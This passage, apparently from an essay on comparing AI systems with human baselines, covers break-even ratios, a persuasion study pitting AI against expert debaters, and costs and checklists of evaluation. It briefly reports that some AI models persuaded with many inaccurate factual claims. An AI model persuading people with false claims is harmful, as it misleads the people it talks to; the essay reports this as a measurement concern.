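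Evaluators should also report a margin of error for the break-even ratio. If the human's mistakes and the AI's are unrelated, the 95% interval for the ratio of 0.25 runs from about 0.04 to 0.62. The interval is wide because only 100 of the example's 1,000 cases needed action, which makes the difference in misses uncertain. Since 0.5 is inside the interval, someone who thinks a false alarm is half as bad as a miss can't be confident that the human is better.

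### Reporting across settings

A study can also show how its result changes with the test conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) does this for persuasion, which is a skill rather than a decision but raises the same problem of comparison. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the AI's lead in points over different groups of people and under different conditions.

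| Comparison | AI's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |
| Coached debaters, with the AI held to human speed and length | 0.0 | −1.7 to 1.6 |
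| All human persuaders, 5 to 10 months later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

The debaters were a demanding baseline. They had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but the AI still outperformed them. It wrote almost 300 words per message with practically no delay, while the coached debaters wrote about 60 words and took nearly two minutes. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' earlier length and speed, its lead disappeared.

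The 4.1-point lead is the relevant figure for a campaign choosing between an AI and hired debaters to send messages, since the campaign would have no reason to slow the AI down. The tie matters more for judging whether the AI argues better word for word, and it doesn't support that claim. Because the limit changed length and speed together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

A campaign would probably also let its staff use prepared text. In the experiment nobody could paste text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made people slower than they would be in real work. The result for a debater with a file of ready-made paragraphs might be between the tie and the 4.1 points. Testing that would be more useful to a campaign than slowing the AI.

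A campaign that needs lasting changes of opinion would gain much less than the immediate results suggest, because months later the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The score also doesn't measure whether the arguments were true. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and some of the AI models were much less accurate than the people. A charity with a reputation to protect would want evaluators to report the rate of false claims alongside the rate of persuasion.

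Evaluators can't test every setting, but they can at least test people under the conditions in which they would really work, and add a version in which people and the AI system have the same time and tools. If evaluators change one condition at a time, they can see which one accounts for the difference in performance. For questions about images, Kang and colleagues recommend a standard condition in which people read the question first and then look at the image for as long as they like. Other fields could agree on similar standards, which would make results from different laboratories easier to compare.

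### Cost, box-ticking and endless demands

Good human baselines are expensive. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, paying 15 experts $200 an hour for eight hours each costs $24,000 before bonuses, for a single test. Companies run many tests on every model, often under great time pressure, and McCaslin and colleagues accept cost as a valid reason for not having a baseline. However, a company that can't afford one can still publish its model's score without claiming that the model beats experts. Many of the details missing from the studies in these audits, such as the number of participants or the time limit, would have added almost nothing to the cost. A careful baseline can also be reused for several generations of models, provided the test stays the same and its questions don't leak into the training data.

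Evaluators can also complete a checklist without doing a good study. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet their standard even if the evaluation is badly flawed, and Collins and colleagues warn that theirs should not be used to judge a study's quality. A company could satisfy the criteria for human baselines by testing its AI against three tired students and disclosing their qualifications, hours and pay, although readers would then know enough to disregard the result.

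A bigger problem may be that researchers don't follow the checklists. An earlier version of TRIPOD had existed since 2015, but Nagendran and colleagues found that, for 12 of the 29 items they checked, fewer than half of the studies they reviewed complied. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* suggests that STARD-AI's length may put researchers off, and that the checklist's effect will depend on whether journals and regulators adopt it. Adding items for loss ratios and scoring rules could reduce compliance further. Journals might achieve more by requiring one complete sentence about the result in the abstract, where busy readers will see it.

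The objection that critics can always demand a fairer test is harder to answer. When an AI beats amateurs, they can ask for experts, then for experts with more preparation, and then for limits on the AI. In the persuasion study, the AI kept its lead through every improvement to the human side, and none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's. Reporting only the tie would hide a real advantage. Similarly, in diagnosis, giving doctors references reduced the AI's lead but left it at 47 points.

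Asking for another test is reasonable if it would make the comparison more like the system's actual use. Letting doctors consult references does this. Forcing an AI to type slowly usually doesn't, though it may be reasonable if the purpose is to explain why the AI wins. Critics should also say in advance what result would change their minds, as McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to do before testing a model for dangerous abilities, so that they can't change the standard afterwards. A hospital that says it will adopt a system if it beats specialists by ten points can stop testing once the results clearly show whether it does.

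### The opening example in one sentence

A company selling the first AI could truthfully announce that it finds 25% more of the cases that need action than the human does. A competitor could just as truthfully announce that it raises 60% more false alarms. Suppose that the cases were patients with suspicious moles and the human was a single specialist. With these and a few other invented details of the setting, a complete statement of the result would be:

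> Of 1,000 consecutive patients, all followed for a year, 100 proved to have cancer. One specialist, who had the full chart, the scoring rule and no time limit, missed 40 of the cancers and ordered 100 needless biopsies. The AI, with the same chart and a threshold fixed in advance, missed 25 and ordered 160 needless biopsies. The AI therefore did better than the specialist if a needless biopsy does less than a quarter of the harm of a missed cancer, and worse if it does more. The 95% interval for this break-even ratio is 0.04 to 0.62.
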